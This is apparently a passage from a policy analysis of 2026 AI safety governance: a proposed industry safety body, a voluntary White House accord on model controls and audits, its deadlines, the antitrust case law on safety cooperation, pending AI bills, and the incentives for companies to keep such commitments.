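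The working group has discussed well-known people for the top jobs, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organization METR, and Paul Christiano. Christiano would bring expertise but also a conflict of interest, since he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had reportedly not yet approached some of the people on its list.

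### Who is outside

The working group does not expect to evaluate Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round. SAFA would decide which capabilities make a model subject to evaluation, so these developers' models could come under its standards later. The group has not decided who could become a member.

A voluntary body normally needs a developer's cooperation to test its model, but anyone can download an open-weight model. SAFA could therefore test one and publish a bad result even if the developer had never joined and had no say in the test. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA will become a barrier to entry and leave open-weight developers with little influence over the standards.

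Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety altogether and thinks each company should be responsible for making its own products safe, ETV Bharat reports. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was skeptical for a different reason, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution that may not solve the problem.

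### What the Accord promises

Five days after the SAFA report, Zuckerberg and Huang signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signatories were Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft, a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, was not among the six companies represented.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

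1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

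The controls must also prevent models from hacking technical systems or otherwise gaining access to them in unintended ways. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices.

The Accord applies to models in training, so it covers dangers that a test just before release would miss. But it sets no limit on models' capabilities and does not require a company to delay a model that its auditor considers unsafe. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it neither appoints a common auditor nor chooses a single method of testing. Each company can therefore pick an auditor that suits it, as factories did in Gujarat. Zuckerberg may have been able to sign because the Accord leaves each company in charge of its own products.

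The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is another of its leaders (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Defense Department's Emil Michael will build a system for labs to report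 hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force's leaders warned companies that late reports and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting.

### What is due by the end of January

On December 3 the task force met the six companies and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* and Sputnik quote the White House statement, and together they give these dates:

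| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| **December 31, 2026** | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 2 and 3 |
| **December 31, 2026** | Announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas | 1 |
| **January 31, 2027** | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place | 1 |
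| **January 31, 2027** | "Aim to have" an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance | 4 |

Some reports make these promises sound firmer than they are. 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) says that the companies promised to set up their board committees by January 31, but the statement says only that they will aim to have the committees meet by then. Sputnik's introduction mentions minimum standards for AI oversight, which could suggest one set for the whole industry, but the statement refers to internal standards, so each company can write its own.

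The table gives no date by which the technical controls must be working. By the end of December, a company only has to announce when it intends to introduce them, so an auditor hired that month might have little to audit at first. The statement names cybersecurity and biosecurity as critical areas, but 凤凰网 notes that the full list is still undefined.

TNOnline reported that the companies also stressed the need for standards on auditing their controls. They are hiring auditors before anyone has agreed on what an audit should involve. SAFA's planned auditor qualifications could fill this gap, if Meta, Nvidia and xAI accepted them.

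### Cooperation that antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, applies to agreements among competitors even when they concern safety. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most others by weighing the harms to competition against the benefits. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their damages.

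Making the public safer does not count as a benefit in this calculation unless it also helps competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition and only Congress could make an exception. AI developers who agreed to slow down because competition was making them careless would be relying on almost the same argument.

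Shared tests are much safer legally. If SAFA publishes a test for biological risk and each developer decides for itself what to do about the result, customers learn more about the products and developers remain free to compete. Two federal laws reduce the risk further. One lets companies that notify the government of a joint research venture limit their liability to actual damages, and the other, passed in 2004, extends that protection to standards bodies. But the 2004 law protects only the body itself, not the companies that take part, and only if the body's procedures are open and balance the interests of those affected. SAFA might not qualify if its three founders wrote the standards without open-weight developers.

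Even joint research can become illegal if companies use it to avoid competing. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the major American carmakers, accusing them of using a joint program on pollution controls to delay introducing the equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting the accusation. SAFA's members should therefore remain free to run stricter tests than SAFA requires and to adopt better safeguards before their rivals.

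The table gives a rough ranking of what SAFA's members might do together, from safest to riskiest.

| Joint act | Main legal danger |
|---|---|
| **Publish a shared safety test** | Small, if each company decides how to respond to the results |
| **Share details of a security flaw** | Small, unless they also reveal prices or release plans |
| **Certify auditors** | Auditors can sue if the criteria are arbitrary or favor friends of the founders |
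| **Refuse to supply a developer that fails a test** | A court may see a boycott |
| **Agree to delay releases** | A court may see a limit on output, which is illegal whatever its purpose |

A developer can still slow down on its own. Anthropic, for example, has committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access without waiting for its rivals to do the same. When Amodei called for a slower pace in a September essay, Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him. Their agreement is not itself a conspiracy, but it could become evidence of one if all three companies then postponed their models by the same number of weeks.

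The companies may also jointly ask the government to impose a delay, because antitrust law generally does not apply to lobbying. If Congress or an agency then orders the delay, each company is obeying the law instead of an agreement with its competitors.

### Keeping rivals out

Safety standards can seriously harm competition when the people who write them sell a rival product. In the early 1980s, American building codes generally followed a private association's model code for electrical wiring. A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects the wires, wanted the code to allow its product. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable, even though they had followed the association's voting rules.

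Suppose SAFA required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release, which open-weight developers cannot do. If Google and other cloud companies then agreed not to host any model that failed the standard, an open-weight developer could make the same kind of complaint as the plastic conduit maker. It would be safer for SAFA to publish its reasons and let each cloud company decide independently.

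A license from a state would not automatically solve the problem. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's official board for regulating dentists were practicing dentists elected by other dentists. When beauty salons and kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. The FTC accused the board of stifling competition. The board argued that it was exempt from antitrust law because it was a state agency.

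In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that when people active in a market control the board that regulates it, the state must actively supervise what they do. The supervisor can't be another competitor, and it must review the substance of decisions, not just the procedure, with the power to veto or change them. It is not enough that the state could step in. If California licensed SAFA but did not supervise it, SAFA would be no better protected than the dental board, and probably worse, because it would not be a state agency.

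OpenAI says the companies need no antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety, though AFP has reported the opposite view. OpenAI is probably right about shared tests, incident reports and the other functions reported for SAFA, as long as each member makes its own release decisions. It would be wrong about a joint pause or any penalty severe enough to drive a developer out of the market. A waiver would also help with less risky cooperation, because even a company that expects to win a lawsuit might avoid a project that could expose it to triple damages.

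The FTC's chairman has warned about safety rules that shut out competitors. His warning matters more because the FTC enforces antitrust law and he also helps lead the task force that oversees the Accord. He could encourage the companies to develop common standards through the task force and then investigate those standards at the FTC.

### What a statute or the Defense Production Act could protect

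Congress could give a national AI body the strongest antitrust protection. The brokers' experience suggests that this protection, too, should depend on supervision. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a broker without telling him why. The Supreme Court held that he could sue, partly because the SEC had no power to review the order. In 1975 the Court gave the Exchange immunity for fixing its members' commissions, normally a flagrant antitrust violation, because the SEC had the power to review those rates and had used it. An AI statute would therefore be most reliable if it listed the protected activities and gave the supervisor control over each one.

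The Defense Production Act offers a narrower route that does not need a new law. Once the president finds that conditions may threaten national defense or preparedness, a federal agency can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies. Justice Department and FTC officials take part in the meetings to draft it, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. A company sued for carrying out the agreement has a defense if it proves that it stayed within the terms. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate the distribution of medical equipment during the pandemic.

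For AI, such an agreement could cover a delay after several developers discovered the same dangerous capability. It would not require anyone to join or stay, and it would expire within five years unless the government renewed it. It would also need an administration willing to sponsor it, and in September the White House wanted the companies to settle standards among themselves.

The latest bills in Congress would put the government in charge of the hardest decisions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three: the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before each release. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how fast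 a developer's models gain capabilities. A developer ordered to slow down would not need an agreement with its rivals, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. But most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and in early December none of the three bills was close to becoming law.

If one of these bills passes, SAFA could still help by writing technical standards or certifying the private verifiers that FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on. It could also hinder the official regulator if its founders, like the British publishers, preferred their own.

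### What a company would lose by breaking its word

SAFA's enforcement powers have not been announced. As a voluntary body, it could publicly criticize members, withdraw their certificates or expel them. Suppose some business customers insist on a SAFA certificate, and losing it would cost a developer $100 million in profit. If the chance of being caught breaking a standard is 0.4, the expected penalty is $40 million. A developer that gains $200 million by breaking the standard and releasing early has an expected net gain of $160 million. If it resigns openly and is certain to lose the certificate, it still has a net gain of $100 million.

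If federal agencies and insurers also required the certificate, losing it might cost $600 million. The expected penalty would then be $240 million, more than the gain, and resigning would cost even more. SAFA can't impose those requirements, so the government and the insurers would have to, as the nuclear insurer does when it requires utilities to belong to INPO.

Members could instead sign contracts requiring anyone who breaks a standard to pay a large sum. American courts generally refuse to enforce such a clause if the sum is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss. When a developer skips a safety test and nothing goes wrong, its competitors may struggle to show that they lost much.

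The companies will probably keep the Accord's promise to hire an auditor by December 31, because it is cheap and everyone can see whether they have done it. The promise to fix every problem the auditor finds could be very expensive to keep. The auditor reports to the company's own board, so the White House may not learn of a problem left unfixed.

If the government did find out that a developer had broken the Accord, it would have some informal ways to retaliate, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. Suppose a ten-week suspension would cost a developer $500 million. If the government would suspend the model with a probability of 0.4 when the developer broke the Accord, the expected loss would be $200 million, just enough to cancel the gain from breaking it. But the government might also suspend a developer that had kept the Accord, for political reasons or because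 it misjudged a risk. If the probability of that is 0.25, keeping the Accord reduces the expected loss by only 0.15 × $500 million, or $75 million. Unpredictable punishment is therefore a poor way to enforce a promise, even when it is severe.

Existing laws might give the promises some force. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers by breaking public promises, but a first offense often leads to an order to behave better, and large fines usually come only if the company disobeys it. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it in 2019, seven years in which an AI developer might release several generations of models.

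State law is quicker, but its penalties are small. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that wrote a SAFA standard or an Accord commitment into its framework would be legally bound to follow it there. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. According to Tam, in *United States*, Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. These should make violations easier to detect, but a $1 million fine would not deter a developer that stood to gain $200 million from a violation.
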